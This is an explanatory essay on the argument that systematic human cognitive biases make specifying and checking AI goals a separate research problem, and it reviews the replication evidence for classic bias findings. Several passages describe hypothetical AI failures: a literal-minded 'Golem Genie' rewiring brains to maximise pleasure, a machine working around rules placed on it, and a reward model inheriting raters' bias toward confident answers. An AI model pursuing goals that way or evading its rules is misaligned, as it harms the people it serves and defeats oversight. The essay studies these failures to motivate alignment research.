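# Human cognitive biases as an argument for designing friendly artificial intelligence

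## The argument, its terms and its origins

Cognitive biases are systematic errors in the way people judge, remember and choose. Psychologists have catalogued them for more than half a century. Since the early 2000s, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that because people err in predictable ways, they are poorly placed to tell a very capable AI system what to pursue, or to notice afterwards that it is pursuing something else. They conclude that designing an AI system that reliably benefits people is a separate research problem from making the system capable.

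### Terms

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic, predictable departure of human judgement from a stated standard such as logic, probability theory or known fact. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) borrows a classic example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which asks whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter. Most people wrongly answer that more words start with R, because words like "rope" come to mind faster than words like "park". They judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Psychologists call such mental shortcuts heuristics. Heuristics often give good approximate answers, and biases are the errors they produce when they don't.

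Much of the argument depends on human biases being "systematic". Random errors mostly cancel out when many people's judgments are averaged, but a systematic error remains however many people are polled, because they all lean the same way. Similarly, if a bathroom scale wobbles by a kilogram in either direction, averaging twenty readings gives a decent estimate, but if its dial is set two kilograms too high, the average will be too high as well.

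*Friendly AI* is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI system designed so that its goals reliably benefit people. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), applied it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He capitalises the F to distinguish the technical sense from the everyday one, since a chatbot with a warm manner need not be Friendly. He illustrates the idea with a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. A Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side in fact minimises accidents.

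*Value alignment* is the later and wider term for making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want or value. It also covers modest systems. For example, a route planner might minimise journey times, as its designers asked, by sending lorries past a primary school, which they did not want.

*Specifying* a goal means setting what a system should pursue, by writing it down, giving examples or rating the system's behaviour. *Checking* a goal means judging from the system's behaviour or output whether it pursues what its makers intended. For example, someone ordering a new kitchen specifies what she wants when she describes it to the builder, and she may describe a kitchen she will dislike living with. She checks the result when she walks round the finished room, where she can see the tiles but not the wiring behind them.

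### How a language model gets its goals

A modern language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, acquires its behaviour through training, and nobody writes a goal into it directly. In *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts, piece by piece, how an enormous body of text continues. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, helpful or not. Developers then usually train it on worked examples of good answers, and afterwards use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from these marks to predict which answers people will prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Many developers add further stages, such as ratings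 by other AI models that follow written principles, or rewards for mathematics and code that a program can verify. The model's "goal", so far as the word fits, is whatever tendency this training leaves in its settings, partly shaped by people's preferences between answers.

### The argument in four steps

1. Human judgement errs systematically. People's mistakes lean in shared directions, so adding more people does not cancel them.
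2. These errors enter an AI system's goals wherever people supply or test those goals: when someone states a goal, when a system infers one from behaviour, when raters score answers, and when reviewers check the work.
3. A capable system acts on the goal it received, errors included, and the result may be hard to reverse.
4. People therefore need to set and check goals by methods that do not rest on unaided judgement, and finding such methods takes research.

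Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about medicines, and its raters, like many readers, find a confident answer more convincing than an equally accurate hedged one. Averaging the ratings of a thousand people cancels out their individual quirks but not the preference they share, so the reward model learns to favor confidence. The language model trained with it then becomes more confident than its knowledge warrants. Before release, the company asks a panel of reviewers to look over some answers. If the reviewers share the raters' preference, they approve the answers, and the review misses the error because the same bias affected both the goal and the check.

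Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of a chapter on AI and global risk, divides the ways an attempt to build friendly AI can fail into two "informal fuzzy categories". *Philosophical failure* is trying to build the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. *Technical failure* is building something that does not work the way its makers think it does. He adds that the border between them is thin, because in theory people say what they want before working out how to get it, but in practice they often need deep technical understanding to know what they want.

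The third step is the most alarming. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrate it with a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe for ever. It has unprecedented power, so it reaches its goals by methods that nobody expected. It also takes instructions literally, without the common sense a human servant would use to soften a bad one. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each endlessly reliving one pleasant experience. Muehlhauser and Helm think that a machine far better than people at achieving its goals would resemble the genie in both respects, and that its makers would have only one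 chance to get it right.

Yudkowsky had built the same worry into his ground rules in 2001. A design for Friendly AI may not depend on the system having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a solution might work for a while but would fail in the long term. He also assumes, as a precaution, that nobody can constrain an advanced AI by force. On these assumptions, errors in the original goal matter a great deal because designers cannot rely on correcting them later. The step also has a milder form, which assumes neither genies nor superintelligence, only that correction comes late and takes a lot of resources.

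The fourth step has a model in computer engineering. An engineer cannot show by reading alone that a chip with 155 million transistors is correct. Yudkowsky points out that a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, but a person reading through it is likely to miss an error. He wrote in 2006 that present software could not find such a proof by itself either. Engineers therefore have a person choose the next intermediate result to aim for, a complex program generate a formal proof of it, and a simple program verify every step. The person is still essential, but the result's soundness no longer depends on someone staying attentive through ten billion steps. The fourth step amounts to the hope that a comparable method exists for goals, and the claim that nobody will find it without looking.

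### Three conclusions

People who accept the argument have drawn at least three different conclusions from it, and they often run them together.

The argument also bears on timing, as a reason to study the problem before building. Yudkowsky feared that if the wider field paid too little attention to the risks of powerful AI, the tools for making it friendly would not exist by the time someone could build it. In his view, ignorance is not deadly as long as the builders know they are ignorant, but a mistaken belief that a system would be friendly could lead to catastrophe. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that mistakes are hard to reverse, because builders who could easily fix each error as it appeared could learn by building.

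One conclusion drawn from the argument is that programmers should not write an AI's goals by hand as a list of values or rules. Yudkowsky sometimes summed up Friendliness in conversation as, in part, "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he warned that the summary would make sense to other people but not to a young AI. Human listeners fill in what the phrase leaves out without noticing. This conclusion depends only on the claim that people misstate what they value or state it incompletely, so it would hold even if they were excellent judges of finished work.

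One version of the argument concludes that people should not trust a reviewer's unaided checking of an AI system. It assumes only that people misjudge what they see. It would hold even if someone had specified the goal perfectly, because the system might still have learned a different one.

A project can follow one of the last two conclusions without following the other. RLHF avoids handwritten goals, because the reward model learns from people's choices, but those choices are very often unaided judgements. The chip engineers write an exact specification by hand, then have a machine check whether the design meets it. So an objection to one conclusion, or a remedy for the problem it concerns, may not affect the other.

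### Origins

Doubts about whether people know their own goals well enough to give them to a machine are older than the term "friendly AI". Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous". He thought people flatter themselves when they believe they know what they want and merely cannot express it clearly enough. He saw the greatest danger in giving such ambiguous goals to programs designed to make themselves more and more powerful.

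The Singularity Institute released *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length text, on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky first imagined a perfect result and left the compromises for later. He remarked that twenty futurists would give twenty answers about how a friendly AI would behave, so his ideal system would not depend on any one of them. A perfect Friendly AI acts rightly even if one of its programmers is mistaken about what the right action is, and a "truly perfect" one does so even if all of them are. This is an early version of the concern with human error, though it focused on programmers' moral and philosophical mistakes and owed little to laboratory psychology. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised the theory's account of what Friendliness is. He proposed that the system should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, rather than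 what they now say they want.

Psychology became part of the argument two years later. In *Two draft papers*, an email sent to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) announced drafts of two chapters for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. One introduced the experimental study of human error, and the other was to serve as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. He advised anyone reading both to start with the chapter on biases and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* now point to the new chapter on AI.

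Yudkowsky repeats the advice in the August draft of the AI chapter. He writes that many biases grow stronger under time pressure, mental load or sparse information, so reducing them matters more when the question is harder. His main example is *anthropomorphism*, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. He cites an experiment in which Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When participants answered questions about the stories or retold them, they tended to picture Uncomp as something like a person, with a person's limits. A designer who makes the same mistake may assume a machine has good intentions that nobody has built into it.

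The book, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, was published in 2008 and contains both chapters, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* and *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. The chapters present the biases mainly as a warning to people assessing a danger. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Helm put psychology to a further use, drawing on research into motivation, moral judgement and economic choice to support the claim that human values are complex and hard to specify. That claim concerns what an AI's goal should contain as well as the size of the risk.

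Their chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which also contained a chapter by Yudkowsky on friendly AI. The philosopher Colin Allen replied to it in his commentary on *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Allen found little to fault in the warning about philosophical and technical failure, but he compared it to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, and wanted to know what engineers should actually do. He noted that a system that reasons explicitly from the top down would probably fail in different ways from one whose behaviour emerges from many implicit processes, and that any risk assessment would have to depend on the engineering.

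After 2015, the question of how to design friendly AI moved into machine learning, mostly under the name of alignment. Researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to treat it as a matter of training, asking what a learning system should conclude about a person's goals from that person's actions, corrections or ratings. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI later used the same basic method as part of training language models, including ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By then, the human errors at issue included those of hired raters who compared answers many times a day, as well as those of a few programmers trying to define the good.

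## How well the evidence for cognitive biases holds up

The argument's first step is that human judgement errs systematically. The evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments that mostly share one design. The experimenter starts from a norm that correct answers must obey, such as a known fact like the height of Mount Everest, a law of probability, or the requirement that people choose the same way when only the wording of a question changes. The experimenter then sets a task on which a suspected mental shortcut would push answers away from the norm in a particular direction, and checks whether they move that way. Without a predicted direction, the wrong answers might be random error.

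The norm for judging choices between risky options usually comes from economics. Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the theory of decision under risk grew out of a logical analysis of games of chance. Its founders meant it to model how an idealised decision maker behaves, not how real people do. Experiments in which people break its rules therefore don't refute the theory as a norm, though critics dispute whether it is the right one.

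### Four classic results

In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told 152 students that an unusual disease would probably kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 of them for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of the students chose A. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. This is a *framing effect*, a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in both hypothetical and real choices about money.

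*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

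In the third result, people violate the conjunction rule, which is that the probability that A and B are both true can't exceed the probability that A is true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked participants to judge how probable various statements about her were. In one version, which Yudkowsky recounts, 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the ranking must be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

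The fourth result is overconfidence. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa (1982) asked people to give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to questions such as how many eggs the United States produces in a year. About 20 of 1,000 true answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did, because the ranges were far too narrow for what people knew.

Anchoring and overconfidence can combine in ordinary professional work. Yudkowsky imagines an analyst who asks the world's leading expert on an explosive how strong a radio signal would set it off. The expert says about 4,000 terawatts, then, when pressed for a 98% range, offers 500 to 80,000. The first figure anchors the range. A major American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975 collected expert opinion this way.

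### What survived replication

From about 2011, psychologists found that many published findings in their field disappeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Several large projects then tested well-known effects with far more participants. They mostly report results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. At a d of 0.2, a random member of the higher group gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group only 56% of the time. That figure rises to 66% at 0.6 and to about 95% at 2.4.

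*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014), known as Many Labs 1, retested 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello et al., 2018) tested 28 findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen replicated, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. The replications were unlikely to miss a sizeable effect because their samples were large. The median was 7,157 participants per finding, compared with 112 in the original studies, according to the Center for Open Science, which helps to organise such projects.

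The averages conceal a wide split between effects:

| Effect | Original d | Replication d | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four factual questions | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | Many Labs 1 |
| "Allow" against "forbid" in a survey question | 0.65 | 1.96 | Many Labs 1 |
| Disease problem (framing) | 1.13 | 0.60 | Many Labs 1 |
| Sunk costs (using a ticket because one paid for it) | 0.23 | 0.27 | Many Labs 1 |
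| False consensus (assuming others choose as one does) | 0.99 | 1.18 | Many Labs 2 |
| Less-is-better (a dear scarf seems more generous than a cheap coat that costs more) | 0.69 | 0.78 | Many Labs 2 |
| A number in a product's name shifts a sales forecast | 0.30 | 0.04 | Many Labs 2 |
| An American flag in a photo makes people more conservative | 0.50 | 0.03 | Many Labs 1 |
| A picture of money makes people defend the social order | 0.80 | −0.02 | Many Labs 1 |
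| Copying out a story of wrongdoing makes soap more attractive | 1.02 | 0.00 | Many Labs 2 |

The original anchoring figure comes from a different experimental design, so the apparent growth of that effect means little. The failures are more informative. The last three rows are examples of *social priming*, the idea that a passing cue can change people's attitudes or behaviour without their noticing. Kahneman wrote in 2011 that disbelief in such findings was "not an option", but conceded in 2017 that he had trusted studies with too few participants too much.

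In most of the effects that held, the source of the error was part of the question, such as a number to compare with, a description of the options or a price. The priming cues were not part of the question, and neither was the number in the telephone's name. Anchoring is very strong when people are explicitly asked to compare something with the anchor, and close to zero when the anchor is part of a brand name. Some failures don't fit this pattern. An influential experiment had found that people prefer a film star's kiss to $50 when the chance of getting either is 1%, but prefer the money when it is certain. In Many Labs 2 the preference moved slightly the other way, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. Answering a question about one's relationship first was also supposed to tie answers about life as a whole more closely to answers about the relationship,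 but it did not.

An effect can replicate and still be smaller than first reported. Tversky and Kahneman found that 68% of people would travel twenty minutes to save $5 on a cheap item, but only 29% would to save $5 on an expensive one. In Many Labs 2, which updated the prices, the figures were 49% and 32%, so the gap fell from 39 percentage points to 17.

These effects largely point the same way in different populations, which matters for an argument about errors that remain after averaging. In both projects the size of an effect depended much more on the effect being tested than on who took part, and Klein and colleagues found little difference between Western, rich, educated samples and others. But a robust average effect does not show that susceptibility is a stable trait in each person. Attempts to identify people who are especially prone to anchoring have given contradictory results,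 mainly because most tests of it measure individuals unreliably. An organisation would therefore have trouble finding raters to hire who are immune to anchors.

Newer work suggests caution about biases that have not had this treatment. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual test of statistical significance, 49.3% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The sample covers economics, education, politics and other fields as well as psychology, and the classic bias experiments are too old to be in it. Still, it suggests a rough starting estimate of about even odds that a newly announced bias resting on a single study would replicate.

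### Errors by whose standard?

Replication can show that people reliably give certain answers, but not that those answers are mistakes. Some critics have argued that participants in the Linda experiment read the question differently from the experimenters, taking "Linda is a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reproduces a test that addressed this objection by showing each participant only one of the two statements, among others to rank. The feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4, where 1 is most probable. A bet avoids the wording problem altogether. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 if a chosen sequence turned up within twenty rolls. Of 125 students, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red.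 The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the most sustained case against the biases programme. He argues, among other things, that people reason better about counts than about probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already seen this when they asked participants what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of participants broke the conjunction rule, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) tested the idea on problems such as estimating the chance that a woman who tests positive for breast cancer has it, if 1% of women have the disease and the test detects 80% of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. In counts, 10 women in 1,000 have cancer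 and 8 of them test positive, along with about 95 of the 990 healthy women, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or roughly 8%. Across a set of such problems, correct reasoning rose from 16% with probabilities to 46% with counts. A later meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found a rise from 4% to 24%, which means most people still get such problems wrong when given counts.

Gigerenzer's deeper claim is that heuristics are often good tools for the environments in which people use them, a view he calls *ecological rationality*. It has a statistical basis. When a rule learned from past cases predicts new ones, its expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

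error = bias² + variance + noise

Here bias is how far the rule's predictions err in one direction on average, variance is how much they change with the particular cases it learned from, and noise is what no rule could predict. A simple rule that ignores most of the information may be more biased but vary much less, so it can predict better overall. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared a rule that bases each decision on the single best clue with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. Over twenty prediction problems, such as which of two schools had the higher drop-out rate, the simple rule was right about new cases 71% of the time and regression 68%.

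He also accuses his opponents of a *bias bias*, a habit of seeing systematic error where there is none. The earlier example of the letter R illustrates this. Tversky and Kahneman tested five consonants, all of them more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, although most English consonants are more common as the first. Someone who has learned the general pattern and applies it to R, one of the exceptions, makes a sensible mistake.

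Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, who study probability judgement, defend people's reasoning in another way. Costello and Watts (2017) note that the conjunction fallacy helped end the view of people as "intuitive statisticians". They argue that people do follow probability theory, but with random errors. Suppose someone judges how likely an event is by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with probability *e*. An event whose true probability is *p* then gets an average estimate of (1 − 2*e*)*p* + *e*. If *e* is 0.1, a 5% event gets 14% and a 95% event gets 86%. Random errors in memory thus produce a systematic bias, which averaging over people does not remove. If this account is right, it changes the explanation of the error but not the first step of the argument.

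The same is largely true of *resource rationality*, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed. They judge a way of thinking by weighing the expected value of its answers against the time and effort it takes. They explain anchoring as a process in which a person starts from the anchor and adjusts in small steps, stopping when the likely gain in accuracy no longer justifies another step. Their experiments support the prediction that people adjust further when errors matter more and less far when time matters more. So it is reasonable to accept the remaining error in exchange for a quick answer, but that error still affects anyone who relies on the answer.

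Another complaint concerns the number of biases. Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), note that researchers have named more than 200, sometimes giving one bias several names, but don't agree on how to group them or which mental processes cause them. Some biases predict opposite things. The gambler's fallacy leads people to expect a streak to end, while the hot-hand fallacy leads them to expect it to continue, so a critic can use one or the other to explain almost any judgement afterwards. Descriptions of biases also change with new evidence. Psychologists once held that people ignore *base rates*, meaning how common something is to begin with, but reviews now find that people give them too little weight. The number of named biases is therefore poor evidence for the argument, which is stronger when it rests on a dozen effects that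 have survived large tests.

### Expertise, money, training and numbers

Expertise offers limited protection against bias. Kahneman recalled in his 2002 Nobel lecture that his first joint paper with Tversky had found systematic errors in the casual judgements of researchers with statistical training. At a congress in 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the superpowers. A separate group gave a lower probability to a break in relations for any reason. In a study of more than 1,500 patients with coughs, fewer than 20% had pneumonia in the cases where doctors were, on average, 88% confident of it. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, though. When they give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They make similar forecasts every day and learn the result by the next. Kahneman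 and the psychologist Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only where events follow regular patterns and experts get the feedback they need to learn them.

Paying people for correct answers has mixed effects on these errors. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) cite an error rate of 85% for one version of the Linda problem, and found that a small payment for the right answer brought the rate well below that. Benjamin Enke and colleagues (2023) offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to several classic problems, including anchoring and base rates. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems but did little or no better. Extra effort does not help much if a person lacks the right method, which is some evidence against the view that people make these errors only to save effort.

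Warnings do even less. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, 24% of people who knew only what a city had known before a flood thought precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent, and an instruction to beware of hindsight lowered this only to 56%. Practice with feedback works better, though it leaves most of the error in place. After Alpert and Raiffa explained overconfidence to one group and showed them their scores, the share of true answers outside their 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, when it should have been 2%. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that a computer game that gave practice and personal feedback on several biases cut them by about a third immediately, and that they were still about a quarter lower two or three months later.

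Averaging people's guesses does not remove an error they share. In Many Labs 1, some participants were told that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high and others that it is less than 45,500. Their average guesses were about 11,800 and 34,500 feet. Neither is close to the true height of 29,032 feet, even though more than 5,600 people answered. Because the two anchors pull in opposite directions, a mixture of both groups does better than the low group alone. When the way a question is presented causes an error, the organiser can vary the presentation. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest giving each member of a board the same options in a different random order, so that order effects cancel out. This does not correct errors that people already bring to the question.

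Discussion can reduce errors that averaging people's judgments does not. Charness and colleagues found that violations of the conjunction rule in the Linda problem fell dramatically when people could consult each other, and fell more in groups of three than in pairs. One person can prove the answer to the others in a sentence, which isn't possible for many questions about what an AI system should do.

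### What the first step may claim

The evidence shows that people make systematic errors under certain conditions, not that they are irrational in general. When people answer an unfamiliar question once, without learning whether they were right, their answers depend on how the question is worded and on any number it contains. They are also too sure of what they know and overestimate how many others would make the same choice. These errors go in the same direction in many countries. Their size ranges from slight, as with sunk costs, to very large, as with anchoring. They weaken when people think in counts rather than probabilities, get prompt feedback or can check each other's reasoning.

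Gigerenzer reasonably objects that such experiments are a poor guide to everyday life, where people have had years to fit their habits to their surroundings. The objection is weaker when someone is setting goals for a very capable AI system, because nobody has had years of practice at that, the questions are new, and a bad answer might go unnoticed for a long time. In those respects, people who state an AI's goals, or judge its work on matters they can't verify, are more like students guessing at egg production than like weather forecasters.

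Participants are also often answering questions about values, where the standard for a correct answer is weaker. An experimenter can tell the people who saw the low anchor that their average guess was about 17,000 feet too low. In the disease problem, the two groups' choices show that the wording made a difference, but not whether the 72% or the 22% better reflects what people care about.

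## Why people cannot simply write down what they value

Muehlhauser and Helm argue that nobody knows how to write down what people value, in careful prose or in code, before building a machine. Doing so would be an obvious precaution if people's choices shift with the wording of a question. Their case draws on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, and some of it has aged better than the rest.

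### Giving the genie a moral theory

They start with what they call the "moral theory merry-go-round". Someone proposes a theory of right and wrong, a critic finds a case where it gives a repugnant answer, and the revised theory fails in another case. For example, a theory that makes promises binding might forbid someone on the way to a promised lunch from stopping to save the victim of a car crash. This does little harm in ordinary life, because people ignore a theory when it requires something awful. But nobody can ignore the Golem Genie. If nobody has a complete and consistent set of principles ready when it returns, it adopts the first coherent theory that anyone mentions to it.

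The genie is dangerous because it combines what Muehlhauser and Helm call *superpower* and *literalness*. A weak genie that took instructions literally would make small mistakes that its owner could correct, and a powerful genie with common sense would ask what the instruction was for.

Muehlhauser and Helm then consider what a machine might do if its goal came from a simple theory of value. One such goal is to maximise pleasure as neuroscientists define it. On the account they cite, pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine could maximise this gloss by altering everyone's brain so that lying motionless on the ground felt as good as anything can. If the goal is to minimise human suffering, painlessly killing everyone would achieve it completely. Satisfying people's desires is also a problematic goal, because one person's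 desires often clash with another's and some people's desires contradict each other. If someone's answer to the disease problem changes with its wording, no policy can suit both answers. It might also be easier for the machine to rewire people to want something simple than to satisfy the desires they already have.

Rules don't solve the problem either. A machine would try to get around a rule added from outside its goals. A rule placed among its goals, such as "do not harm humans", needs exact definitions of "harm" and "humans", and defining harm as pain raises the same problem as pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm also distrust teaching a machine ethics by example. They retell a story about an army network that seemed to recognise tanks in photographs, until someone noticed that the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. Nobody has found a record of this experiment,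 so it may be a legend, but similar failures do happen. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify which hospital an image came from, and often did worse on images from new hospitals.

The thought experiment doesn't show that every theory would fail, as Muehlhauser and Helm admit, and they name more than a dozen that they leave to the reader. They also assume a particular kind of machine, with an explicit goal that it maximises without limit. Their two lines of argument are also in tension. Their main evidence that a universe of tiny happy minds would be a disaster is that it strikes people as one, yet a few pages later they argue that people's moral reactions are often rationalised emotion. A committed hedonist could reply that the horror is just another bias. A reasonable answer is that the biases in question tip people's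 judgement in close cases like the disease problem, where both options have their supporters, and that only a much larger bias could explain why hardly anyone wants to spend eternity lying on the ground.

### Explaining choices that one did not make

Muehlhauser and Helm then draw on psychology to claim that people don't seem to know their own desires and values. Their main evidence is *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

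Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Counting those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the total to at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than swaps between similar ones. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some participants praised features that only the rejected face had. Lead researcher Petter Johansson and his colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews ruled out that participants had noticed the swap but were afraid to say so.

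Muehlhauser and Helm describe the participants as men, but 70 of the 120 were women. They also wrongly present "I like her smile", said by someone who had chosen a solemn face, as an example of an invented reason. Johansson and colleagues' example is the opposite: a participant holding the photo of the solemn face explains the choice by saying that the woman smiled, which can only refer to the face originally chosen. Some participants therefore still gave their real reasons after the swap, even though they had not noticed it.

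The effect also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the two before the shoppers sampled their favourite again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. A 2012 experiment by Lars Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg is closer to the problem of writing down values. They asked 160 people in Sweden to mark how far they agreed with moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two statements. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked.

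These people's preferences may have changed, not just their memory of what they had said. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) had participants choose again between the same faces, and the participants tended to favour the one they wrongly believed they had picked before. At least some of these preferences were weak enough for a false report of one's own choice to change them. Nobody has shown this for a parent's concern for a child's safety, and it would be surprising if it held there.

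Muehlhauser and Helm also cite patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected, usually to treat severe epilepsy. When the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed the word "walk" only to one patient's right hemisphere, the man got up and left. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not seen the word, and he explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge. These studies involve only a handful of patients, and researchers now disagree about how divided such patients' minds are. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could use either hand to report objects anywhere in their field of view. The older results still show that a person can sincerely give a false explanation for their own actions, but they don't show how often healthy people do so.

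### Moral judgement, smells and soap

For moral values, Muehlhauser and Helm rely on the psychologists Joshua Greene and Fiery Cushman, who argue that apparently rule-based moral thinking is largely emotional. In the best-known experiment on this theme, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about thirty students in 2000. In one of the stories they used, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer rebutted each objection by pointing to details of the story. Many students ran out of reasons but still insisted that it was wrong, a state Haidt calls *moral dumbfounding*.

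Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) offered a less dramatic explanation. They found that many people don't believe the story's assurance that nobody will come to harm. These people have a reason for their verdict, but the experimenter has ruled it out. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2017) still found some participants who admitted they had no reason, though the number varied with the method of measurement. So the experiment gives modest support to the claim that people can't state their reasons for their moral judgements.

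Muehlhauser and Helm also write that moral judgements change when there is fresh bread in the room, when someone has released a faint trace of foul-smelling spray, or when people feel clean. The evidence for these claims is weak. The study they cite for the bread measured how well people did tasks and whether they helped others, not their moral judgements. David Johnson and colleagues (2014) repeated two experiments on cleanliness with more than 300 people, compared with about 80 in the originals, and found effects close to zero. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined fifty studies in which experimenters induced disgust before or during a moral judgement. The average effect was small (d = 0.11), and it disappeared when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. The argument doesn't depend on these findings, because order and wording affect moral judgements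 more reliably.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. The order shifted the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for anyone hoping to have experts write down the principles for a machine. However, Demaree-Cotton (2016) reviewed studies of framing in moral judgement and estimated that about 80% of people's judgements stayed the same.

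### Preferences made on the spot

Two reasonable ways of asking people what they value can give contradictory answers. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) offered people one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careless methods had produced this result, so they repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money and stricter controls, and found the same contradiction. Psychologists call a preference *constructed* if a person forms it while answering a question, so that it depends on how the question is put. If many preferences are constructed, even a careful person may have no settled value to write down.

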